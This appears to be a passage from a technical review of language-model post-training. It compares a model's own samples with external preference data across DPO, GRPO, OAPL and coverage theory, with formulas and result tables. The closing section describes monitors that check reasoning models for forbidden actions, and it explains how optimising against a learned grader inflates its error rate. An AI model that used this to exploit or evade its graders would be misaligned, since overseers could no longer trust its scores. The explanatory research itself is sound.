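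Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well with the judge. This limits the search to policies that are best according to some simple judge, whereas direct training searches all policies that fit the data. Training through a judge therefore adds an assumption that a simple rule distinguishes good answers from bad ones. When that assumption is true, it helps without violating the data-processing inequality.

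By the theorem, judges and policies can express the same judgements. Turning a policy into a judge only requires taking logarithms, but the reverse is harder because it requires working out, for each possible next token, how good the answers that could follow it would be. DPO has to learn those token-by-token values from the start.

There is some evidence that judging summaries is the easier task. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues then changed the task in two ways that should remove the gap:

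- **Two-word summaries.** When the answer is this short, writing it involves almost no planning, so it should be about as hard as judging it. GPT-4o supplied the preferences. An online round improved on offline DPO by only about 1 point.
- **Overlap with a reference.** The researchers replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge that could predict this score would have to know the human summary, and a policy that knew it could simply copy it. An online round brought no improvement. Another pass over the offline data raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

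Compounding errors would also explain the result for two-word summaries, because there are hardly any steps over which errors could accumulate. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because the summaries kept their normal length. However, the reward model may have been inaccurate, since predicting the words of an unseen reference is difficult, and inaccurate labels would not help whichever explanation is correct.

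ROUGE-L is more checkable than human preference, because a program with the reference summary can compute it exactly. Yet the model's own samples helped only with human preference. With a learned judge, the benefit of those samples may therefore depend on how simple the judge is relative to the task, not on whether the task has a right answer. If this account is correct, online training's lead should disappear with unlimited preference data, but the experiments did not reach that point.

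### Labels from outside the data

An exact checker's labels come from outside the preference data, for example from an answer key. When the policy writes a new solution, the checker supplies a label that could not have been derived from the old labels. It also applies the same test however far the policy moves from its starting point, although the test may be incomplete.

If the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, the answer key provides at most about 10 bits of information and none of the working. The model's attempts supply the working, and the checker shows which attempts reached the right number. An external solution also supplies working, but possibly in a form the model can't imitate well.

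A variant of the ROUGE-L experiment could separate the two mechanisms by scoring the new summaries with the actual reference texts instead of the learned reward model the researchers used. Every label would then be correct and carry new information. If the model improved, that would show that an exact checker can make self-generated data useful even when judging is no simpler than writing.

Neither mechanism fully explains Li and Khashabi's results, because the same reward model labelled both sources of data and the self-generated pairs did not have better-informed labels. The judge's simplicity could still matter if that reward model was more reliable on the Llama models' mathematics than on their stories, but they did not measure this.

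### Questions with many correct answers

A judge can also be easier to learn than a policy because a question has many correct answers. A mathematics problem may have millions of valid solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and a learner needs to produce only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied learners that see one correct answer to each training question. They assumed that the rule for correctness comes from a known list of candidates, but assumed nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

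Likelihood training, which picks the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable, can fail in this setting. A small case of the kind used in their proof has one question, 20 possible answers and two candidate rules. The true rule accepts 11 answers and the false rule accepts 10. Both rules accept exactly one answer in common, which the demonstrator always gives. Suppose the learner must choose between two policies, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that one rule accepts. The false rule's policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/10, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/11. Likelihood training therefore picks the false rule's policy, which is right only 10% of the time, however many demonstrations there are.

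The problem remains even with a more flexible set of policies. Suppose one candidate rule accepts only "no" as an answer to each question, while another accepts both "yes" and "no". If the first rule is true, every demonstration is "no", which fits both rules. A policy that memorises "no" for the training questions and answers "yes" to all others gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood, but it is wrong on every new question.

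Joshi and colleagues give a method that learns the rule instead of the demonstrator's habits:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, give the answer with the most support, meaning the largest total weight of rules that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer and delete every rule that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the answer the learner gave.

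The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct, but it makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rules. Because the learner chooses the answer with the most support, the weight added in step 4 cannot exceed the weight removed in step 3, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true rule is never deleted, and its weight doubles with each mistake, reaching $2^M$ after $M$ mistakes. This cannot exceed the total weight, so $M\le\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many correct answers each question has. In the example with 20 answers, it immediately gives the one that both rules accept.

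This result supports learning a judge, but not necessarily training on the model's own answers. All the demonstrations come from outside the learner, and its own answers only help to adjust the weights. The method is also impractical for large models because it keeps a separate weight for every rule. If the judge is a neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters, the guarantee allows up to 32 billion mistakes. The guarantee is useful only when the rule for correctness is simple, a condition that also applies in Swamy and colleagues' account.

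Learning from demonstrators who make mistakes is also difficult, but *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that giving more than one answer can remove this difficulty. Suppose exactly one of two answers is correct and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A learner that must commit to one answer needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to tell which is slightly more common. If the learner may give both and is scored on the better one, it doesn't need to know which is more common. In practice, something has to pick the better answer, and an exact checker can do that.

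### Copying solutions or checking attempts

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares learners that copy correct solutions with learners that receive correctness labels on the model's own attempts. The paper's scoring rewards speed as well as correctness. The model gets no points until it reaches the right answer, then one point for each token left in its budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, solving a problem after 400 tokens scores about 600 points, and solving it after 900 scores about 100.

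Let $H$ be the token budget and $n$ the number of demonstrations or labelled attempts. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only copies has a shortfall relative to its expert on the order of $H/\sqrt n$ points. A simple method that uses the labels has a shortfall on the order of $H/n$. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, these shortfalls are 10 points and 0.1 points, ignoring constant factors. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the budget, the difference between the shortfalls grows as $\sqrt H$.

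The result depends on two properties of the starting model. Its solutions must vary widely in how many tokens they need, because a learner that copies them then uses much of its data to reproduce that variety, including the slow solutions. The model must also have a reasonable chance, $c$, of writing a solution that scores well above its own average, or the labels will identify few good solutions. The guaranteed bound for the method with labels is proportional to $1/c$, so it becomes a hundred times weaker if this chance falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 400.

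Experiments on the MATH dataset compared two methods using Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. One trained the model to copy sequences of wrong solutions followed by a right one. The other sampled several solutions and chose among them with a verifier trained on labelled attempts. The verifier method used computation about eight times more efficiently when answering, and used training data about six times more efficiently. Copying did better on problems whose solutions varied little.

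Both methods used text that the starting model had written, so the experiment isolates the value of verification better than the value of self-generated data. However, the verifier only chose among finished answers and did not train the policy. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 XL to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. This also beat copying, and it nearly matched the expert until the token budget became very large. It then fell slightly behind, probably because the learned verifier lost accuracy, a problem an exact checker would not have had.

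### When every attempt fails

A checker cannot help if it gives every attempt the same label. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method often used to train reasoning models, samples several attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt then scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DPO has the same limitation when a checker supplies the labels, because it needs one right and one wrong answer to form a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half of the mathematics problems in each batch for this reason.

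If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |

If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, eight attempts will include both correct and incorrect answers for the checker to distinguish about 94% of the time. At a 1% success rate, this happens only about one time in thirteen, and reaching 94% would take about 280 attempts. Very easy problems are just as uninformative, since a 99% success rate gives the same figures as 1%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) cites earlier work that puts the strongest learning signal near a 50% success rate, and adjusts the difficulty of hard problems accordingly.

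A learned judge rarely has this problem, because it gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so there is always a best and a worst. But if all eight solutions are wrong, training on that pair teaches the model to prefer one wrong solution to another. A checker would reject all eight and provide no training signal, which is safer but doesn't improve the model.

Models often fail every attempt at a problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics dataset, and it failed all 32 on more than half of the problems. On a set of especially hard problems, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually produced some correct answers to about 6%. Encouraging the model to choose less likely tokens did not make more problems solvable, and it made training unstable. Adding easier problems did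 not help either, because the model mostly improved on those it could already solve.

In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues describe preference training on fresh samples as reshaping what a model already does more than extending it, because the training is limited to what the model writes. The clearest case for external data on a checkable task is that someone else's solution can provide what the model never writes. But Qu and colleagues found that training a model to copy such solutions tended to limit later gains from reinforcement learning, and that mixing them into reinforcement learning as if the model had written them made training unstable.

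Researchers gave a model the opening of a human-written solution and told it to build on it. The model wrote the rest, the checker scored the result, and the model was trained only on the text it had written itself. If an opening raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes a success to learn from rises from 8% to 94%. After training on a mix of problems with and without these openings, the model solved 10% more of the hard problems without help. On two mathematics competitions, its single-attempt accuracy was as high as 58%, compared with 48% before training.

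Practice from a good opening can also help a model when it has to start from nothing. Qu and colleagues attribute this transfer partly to backtracking. The model often returns to steps in the given opening and reconsiders them, so it also visits states that it could reach alone. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses a similar method, with openings that can come from other models or from earlier training runs. In both methods, external text puts the model in a promising position, but the model still trains on text it wrote itself.

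### How fresh the attempts must be

Generating new attempts before every update takes a lot of compute, so it matters how quickly old attempts become less useful. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of GRPO on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One made one update from each batch of attempts, so the data was always current. The other split the batch in half and made two updates, so the second half was one update old when it was used.

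| Test | Slightly old data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.97 | 93.90 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.50 | 55.42 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.21 | 38.37 |

These figures are the percentage of single attempts that were correct. The version trained on fresh data led by 1 to 2 points, but its advantage mostly disappeared when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. By that measure, the version with older data led on AIME 2025, 66.67 to 62.66. The versions also differed in more than freshness. The fresh version used twice as many problems per update, and only the older-data version had a limit on the size of each change and a term encouraging varied output. A gap of 2 points is also less than one problem on a 30-problem competition.

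Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, found that much older attempts can work well with a different loss. Their method, OAPL, minimises

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\big[r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the attempts and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term $\hat V(x)$ is a baseline for the problem, calculated from its $G$ attempts:

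$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\Big)$$

If two of eight attempts are right and $\beta=1$, the baseline is 0.36. The loss is then zero when each right answer is 1.90 times as likely as it was under the model that generated the attempts, and each wrong answer 0.70 times as likely. If the same ratios held for all right and wrong answers, the success rate would rise from 25% to about 48%. Because this target is defined relative to the model that generated the attempts, it stays valid while the policy changes. GRPO has no such fixed target. It keeps raising the probability of right answers and lowering that of wrong ones, and its calculation assumes that the attempts came from roughly the current policy.

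OAPL refreshed its attempts every 50 steps but scored higher on three mathematics competitions than a version of GRPO whose data was at most one step old. In coding, Ritter and colleagues used attempts up to about 400 updates old. Their model matched DeepCoder, an open coding model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 training samples instead of 650,000. They reported the best of four saved versions of their model, which favours it somewhat, and they measured a lower score for DeepCoder than its published one.

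The two studies are compatible, because Hao and colleagues used nearly the same algorithm throughout and varied the age of the data, whereas Ritter and colleagues designed an algorithm for old data. How fast attempts go stale therefore depends on the training method. Old attempts hurt plain supervised fine-tuning much more in the experiment on shortening reasoning models' answers. The studies disagree about variety. Hao and colleagues found that fresh data kept the model's answers more varied, while Ritter and colleagues found that OAPL preserved variety better than GRPO despite using older data.

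OAPL can learn from a model's old attempts, but this does not show that external solutions would work as well. Every attempt in the OAPL experiments came from an earlier version of the same model, and the loss depends on how likely that version was to write it. For the coding experiment, the researchers removed every problem that the starting model had failed on all eight attempts. OAPL makes better use of a model's successes, but it still needs some successes to learn from.

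Lanchantin and colleagues used DPO to test whether fresh samples help, both with and without a checker. With a checker labelling the attempts, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.4% to 53.7% when the starting model generated all of them, to 58.7% when they were fresh at every update, and to 58.9% when they were refreshed every 100 updates. With a reward model labelling answers to ordinary chat requests, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 32.0% to 39.4% with the starting model's answers, to 62.8% with answers fresh at every update, and to 61.1% with answers refreshed every 10 updates. Fresh samples therefore helped at least as clearly without a checker as with one. The chat gain is harder to interpret because the answers also grew longer during training, and the reward model gave long answers higher scores.

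## Why external data can help more when many answers are acceptable

Compounding errors, exact steps and checkers could each explain why a model's own answers help in mathematics and coding. For other tasks, these explanations predict that external data would at best match the model's own answers, yet Li and Khashabi found that external data did slightly better in creative writing and recommendations. Coverage, which measures how well a dataset represents the answers that a trained model, or the best model, would give, could explain that lead. It matters because a model in preference training learns directly only about the kinds of answer that the data compares.

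### Three styles of story

Suppose a model can write good realism, fables and comedies, but writes realism 98% of the time and each of the other styles 1% of the time. Readers like fables and comedies equally, and 60% would choose either over a realistic story. The table shows what 1,000 random pairs of the model's stories would contain, and what 1,000 pairs from an external collection with equal numbers of each style would contain.

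| Pair | Model's own stories | External stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two realistic stories | 960 | 111 |
| Realism and fable | 20 | 222 |
| Realism and comedy | 20 | 222 |
| Fable and comedy | 0.2 | 222 |
| Two fables or two comedies | 0.2 | 222 |

The model's own pairs contain plenty of information about what makes one realistic story better than another, but very little about style. With 20 comparisons, the 95% margin on the 60% preference for fables is about 21 points either way, so the data could easily suggest that readers dislike fables. With 222 comparisons, the margin is about 6 points.

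The missing comparisons would change the trained model a great deal. A 60% preference for a rarer style over realism means odds of 1.5 to 1. If DPO learned these odds exactly with $\beta=0.1$, it would multiply each rarer style's probability relative to realism by $1.5^{10}\approx58$. The model would then write realism 46% of the time and each of the other two styles 27%.

Suppose instead that a mathematics problem has three valid methods, and the model uses one of them 98% of the time. Any correct solution earns full marks, so the model loses nothing by ignoring the other two methods. If its usual method succeeds 40% of the time, about 48% of pairs of its solutions contain one right and one wrong, and it can learn from those pairs. External solutions become useful when the usual method can't solve the problem at all, as happened on the problems where Qu and colleagues' model failed all 32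 attempts.

This contrast depends more on how answers are scored than on the subject. Every correct solution gets the same score, but a judge can score one acceptable story above another. If the judge checked only whether a story was acceptable, a model that wrote nothing but realism could still get full marks. Having many acceptable answers is therefore not enough to give external data an advantage. It has an advantage when readers prefer some acceptable answers to others, or when different readers want different ones, and the model rarely writes the answers they want.

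### Coverage and the DPO guarantee

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to explain why reinforcement learning can do better than DPO on the same preferences. Coverage depends on the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and answers:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy of interest and $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the data. A large ratio means the policy often gives answers that the data rarely contains. If we treat each style of story as a single answer, a policy that wrote only fables would have a ratio of 100 on the model's own stories and 3 on the external ones. If the data contained no fables, the ratio would be infinite.

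Global coverage requires a limit on the ratio for every possible policy, including one that gives only the rarest answer. Local coverage requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the divergence is at most 1, for example, a policy can write fables no more than 36% of the time, so the largest ratio on the model's own stories falls from 100 to 36.

Song and colleagues proved that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the data. For reinforcement learning with a reward model, the bound is $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is never larger and can be much smaller. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee.

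DPO can move probability to an answer outside the data, as in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, and this can happen even when the learned rewards are nearly correct. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and never gives a third. If the best policy gives the first two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, DPO could instead return 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 for the three answers. The first answer is still four times as likely as the second, so the loss is the same, and the implied rewards for these two answers are off by only 0.105. But 10% of the time, the policy now gives an answer that nobody has evaluated. Reinforcement learning would prevent this because it applies the divergence penalty to the policy's own samples.

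The guarantee for reinforcement learning requires the reward model's scores to be bounded. If they lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is 20, so the policy can't always give the same answer if the reference model gives that answer less than about twice in a billion attempts. The limit wouldn't stop the policy from always using one of three story styles, because the reference model would use each style far more often than that. But a particular answer of several hundred tokens is often rare enough for the limit to apply.

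Song and colleagues turned this into a hybrid method called HyPO, which applies DPO to a fixed set of pairs and samples unlabelled answers from the current policy to estimate and penalise the divergence. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% with plain DPO to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. A model's own answers can therefore help even when no one judges them, because they show how far training has moved the model.

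These results don't show that self-generated pairs have better coverage than external ones, because both methods in the theorems learn from the same fixed pairs, which the reference model wrote. The definition of coverage allows any source $\mu$, and responses from other models may well cover the best policy better than the starting model does.

Training can also make good answers that are missing from the data more likely, if they share features with answers in the data. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 features and drew preference pairs from only half of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely, even though it was in the other half. When the answers had no features in common, DPO still made unseen answers more likely on average, but it had no basis for favoring good ones over bad ones. For example, a model trained on pairs of realistic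 stories might learn that readers enjoy surprises and then write more surprising comedies, but it could not learn from those pairs that readers enjoy talking animals.

### Repeated rounds of self-generated data

A model that samples again after each update can improve its coverage. In the story example, suppose training on the first 1,000 pairs raises the shares of fables and comedies from 1% to 5% each. The next 1,000 pairs would then contain about 90 comparisons of realism with fable instead of 20, so the next estimate of readers' preferences would be more accurate.

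Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved that this can happen without deliberate exploration. In each round of DPO they studied, an annotator labelled a new batch of pairs from the current policy. They measured coverage by how much a policy's answers vary in each feature where the target policy's answers vary. If each batch is large enough, every update moves the policy closer to the target, into a region where coverage is better.

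Let $C$ be the worst coverage at the starting distance, $R$ the largest allowed distance from the starting policy to the target, and $\epsilon$ the error that the developer will accept. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the two approaches need this many pairs:

$$\text{starting model only: }\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{repeated rounds: }\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\Big)$$

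With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a method that samples only from the starting model needs about 100,000 pairs, and repeated rounds need about 3,900.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the annotator must label according to the true preferences. The policy's log probabilities must depend linearly on fixed features, apart from the starting policy's contribution, and the target must be a policy of this kind. The target's answers must vary in every feature, and coverage must worsen in a regular way with distance from the target. A real language model's features change during training, so the result is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting how many samples training needs.

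Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 45.4% after three rounds of training with new answers each time, and to 41.3% after three passes over the first round's answers. This result fits the mechanism, but the model generated all the answers in both versions, so the experiment did not test external data.

Repeated rounds cannot help if the first batch contains no good answers. If the model wrote a fable once in a million stories, 1,000 pairs would contain none 99.8% of the time, and the model would start the next round having learned nothing about fables. Kim and colleagues' threshold for the batch size reflects this, because $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a method that treats alignment as a game between policies. In its worst case with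 $\beta=0.01$, there is a 95% chance that the policy stays well short of the best one until it has drawn about 900 million samples. With $\beta=0.1$ the bound rules out nothing, so the risk depends heavily on how far the developer wants the policy to move.

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to cover all the features evenly. In theory, this method reaches the target in two rounds, and the number of pairs it needs no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. This is a theoretical argument for mixing self-generated data with outside data, but UltraFeedback is a collection of responses from 17 models, and nobody computed its distribution for this purpose.

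### Tests of variety, mixing and quality

If external data helps because it is varied, making a model's own answers more varied should help too. Li and Khashabi tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. One was to raise the sampling temperature. The other was to ask the model for an answer, then keep asking for a different one until they had four. They used the same reward model as before to pick the best and worst of each set of four for DPO.

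| Training pairs | Win rate | Average of eight benchmarks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, temperature 1 | 26.94 | 60.21 | −9.44 |
| Own, temperature 2 | 26.77 | 59.44 | −10.56 |
| Own, temperature 3 | 26.18 | 58.83 | −10.77 |
| Own, prompted for variety | 21.41 | 58.27 | −10.75 |
| Half own, half external | 29.41 | 63.06 | −3.39 |

Neither method helped. The untrained model's win rate was 24.36, so training on answers prompted for variety made the model worse. Li and Khashabi read samples of the answers and concluded that most were varied but poor.

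Raising the temperature is a crude way to get a different kind of story. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 3 to about 0.68 and 0.32. This happens at every token, so the model makes odd choices more often within a realistic story, but it may still not write a fable.

These tests cannot show whether variety helps, because quality fell at the same time. Quality doesn't fully explain the results either, since the answers prompted for variety had almost the same average reward as those at temperature 3 but led to a win rate 4.8 points lower. The model wrote the prompted answers in response to an extra instruction, so they may have been less like what it would write for the original prompt.

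Li and Khashabi varied the proportions of external data and the model's own answers while keeping the total amount of data the same, and an even split did best with both starting models. The mixture beat external data alone by 6.4 points with Tulu but by only 1.5 with Llama, which is within the margin of error for 805 prompts. It also beat HyPO in all four combinations of model and dataset, for example by 20.64 to 18.11 with Tulu and UltraFeedback. Labels on the model's own answers may therefore add something beyond what HyPO gets from unlabelled ones.

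Li and Khashabi then tested four ways to choose which external pairs to keep: by total reward, probability under the starting model, the gap in reward between the two answers, and how dissimilar the answers were. They kept between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback in each test. Selecting by total reward gave the best results except at 50%. Mixing the top 40% by reward with an equal amount of self-generated data improved the model further.

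This weakens the case that variety explains why external data helps. Of the four selection methods, choosing the most dissimilar answers is the closest to selecting for variety, and it usually did worse than selecting for quality. Keeping only high-reward pairs improved the results, even though it probably removed much of the weaker models' writing and so narrowed the range of answers. External data may help partly because its answers are better, since UltraFeedback's pool includes GPT-4. A cleaner test would compare training on external stories in one style with training on stories of equal quality in three styles.

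### How training narrows the range of answers

External data can lack variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through several versions of post-training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Supervised fine-tuning on the written reasoning of just two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. A second fine-tuning, on data from a wider range of sources, reduced the loss to 38%. DPO and reinforcement learning then increased it to 66% in the finished model.

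By contrast, versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own attempts, kept 93%. A narrow external source can reduce variety far more than training on the model's own answers. However, the training methods and the number of stages also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

The creative writing results show how little a typical evaluation rewards variety. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the fully post-trained models. Yet a language model judge preferred the fully post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons. AlpacaEval also judges one answer per prompt, so a model gains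 nothing there from being able to write in three styles. Varied training data could raise its score only by helping it find a style the judge likes better.

A post-trained model's 16 final answers to a grade-school mathematics problem amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones. This lack of variety did little to reduce single-attempt accuracy, and the reasoning version answered 93% of the problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model.

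Self-training can still narrow a model, especially when the model also supplies its own labels. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reviews earlier work in which repeated post-training raised first-attempt accuracy but reduced variety and performance on unfamiliar problems, and groups this with other cases where one score rises as other abilities decline. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a loop in which the model samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct and trains on it. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first would win a vote among nine samples 73% of the time. If the model then gave that answer 73% of the time, it would win the next vote 94% of the time. After two rounds, the second answer would almost disappear, whether or not it was right.

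Adding unusual examples does not necessarily reverse the narrowing. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including some metaphors. When none of the metaphors was about time, the model still tended to write that time is a river. After they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, "river" was still the most common choice, at 48%. The model needed five to seven copies of the example to learn the comparison. When the added example matched the model's existing favourite, one copy was enough to strengthen it. The study used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs, but the result suggests that a few fables in a large dataset might have little effect on a model that strongly favours realism.

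### Learning from weaker models

The external answers don't have to be better than the model's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of UltraFeedback answers, all from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

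DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues counted bold section headings. The starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. The model learned from the pairs to add headings, and it added far more than any example contained. Song and colleagues described this kind of extrapolation, and the experiment shows that it can go too far.

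The method also works in mathematics. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters over those from one with 0.5 billion. On grade-school problems, the two Qwen models scored 66.2% and 39.2%, both below Tulu's 76.0%, but the training raised Tulu's score to 79.8%. The only label was which model was larger, so external data can help on a checkable task even when no one checks the answers. The experiment did not include pairs chosen from Tulu's own attempts, so we can't tell which source would have helped more.

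In a separate test, Geng and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers with those of a smaller model in the same family. Training the model to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it with the labels reversed lowered the score to 63.2. This is another hybrid recipe, which uses the external answers only as examples to move away from.

These results seem to conflict with Li and Khashabi's finding that the quality of external pairs mattered more than the gap between the answers. Geng and colleagues found that better answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, and beyond that they added little. A wider gap also stopped helping beyond about half a point on a five-point scale. Many of UltraFeedback's answers may have been worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own, in which case removing the worst would help.

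For coverage, a dataset therefore needs to contain the right contrasts, but it doesn't need to contain the best answers. A mediocre fable paired with a worse realistic story could still shift the model toward fables, though it would also shift the model toward any other features that distinguished the fable from the story.

### Training on values

Missing contrasts are easiest to see when people disagree about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the first kind, raters never get to choose it, and no training method can learn that anyone wanted it.

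Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and ran 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. In every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred answers with secular or traditional values, and answers that emphasized self-expression or security. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

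The researchers then trained Llama models to favour each of these values, using DPO and other methods. Models trained on independent samples from a single model did little better than chance against the original. Using answers from 21 different models did not fix this, because all 21 leaned the same way. Training worked when the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". These sets included an answer with traditional values 60% of the time, and the models fine-tuned on them won roughly 70% to 90% of their comparisons.

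This is the strongest evidence that coverage matters on subjective questions, but it doesn't show that external data is better in itself. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the trained models, had also written the answers, so its own text was enough once the prompt produced answers that differed in the right ways.

Zhang and colleagues' study also qualifies Li and Khashabi's result on prompting for variety. Li and Khashabi used a model with 8 billion parameters, asked for a different answer each time without saying how it should differ, and scored general quality. Zhang and colleagues generated the answers with a much larger model, named the kind of difference they wanted, and scored whether the trained model expressed a particular value. The two studies had similar results for temperature, which had no consistent effect on the range of values in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

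A small experiment suggests that the type of feedback matters too. In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, a post for the AI company Baseten, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a written set of principles. The teacher was a copy of the same model with the principles in its prompt. The student became better at rejecting nonsensical questions when the teacher scored each token of the student's own answers. It did not improve when it learned from answers the teacher had written, or when it wrote its own answers and received a single score for each. The test had only 50 questions, and spotting nonsense is closer to a checkable skill than to a choice between values. But because the teacher already had the principles, the student did not have to discover them by sampling, and that step fails when a model never writes the answers some people want.

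## Checkers and monitors for reasoning models

Nobody can read all of a reasoning model's working, so developers use other programs to check most of it. Step graders score the working one step at a time. Monitors, usually other language models, check what a model writes and does for mistakes or forbidden actions. These graders and monitors also learn from some distribution of outputs, and the model they check keeps changing.

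Suppose the policy gives no answer more than $C$ times as often as the source of the grader's training data does. Then the grader's error rate on the policy's answers is at most $C$ times its error rate on that source. Using a grader to choose between answers raises $C$ even if the policy stays the same. For example, if the 1% of a model's answers that a grader scores highest are all wrong, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers selects one of them 15% of the time. Choosing from 16 answers can make an answer at most 16 times as common. Training a policy to score well with the grader also makes high-scoring answers more common, but without a fixed limit.

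### How step graders learn

A step grader, also called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step of a solution is right. Lambert describes the usual training method, which needs a right-or-wrong label for every step and lowers this loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[z_i\log r_i+(1-z_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

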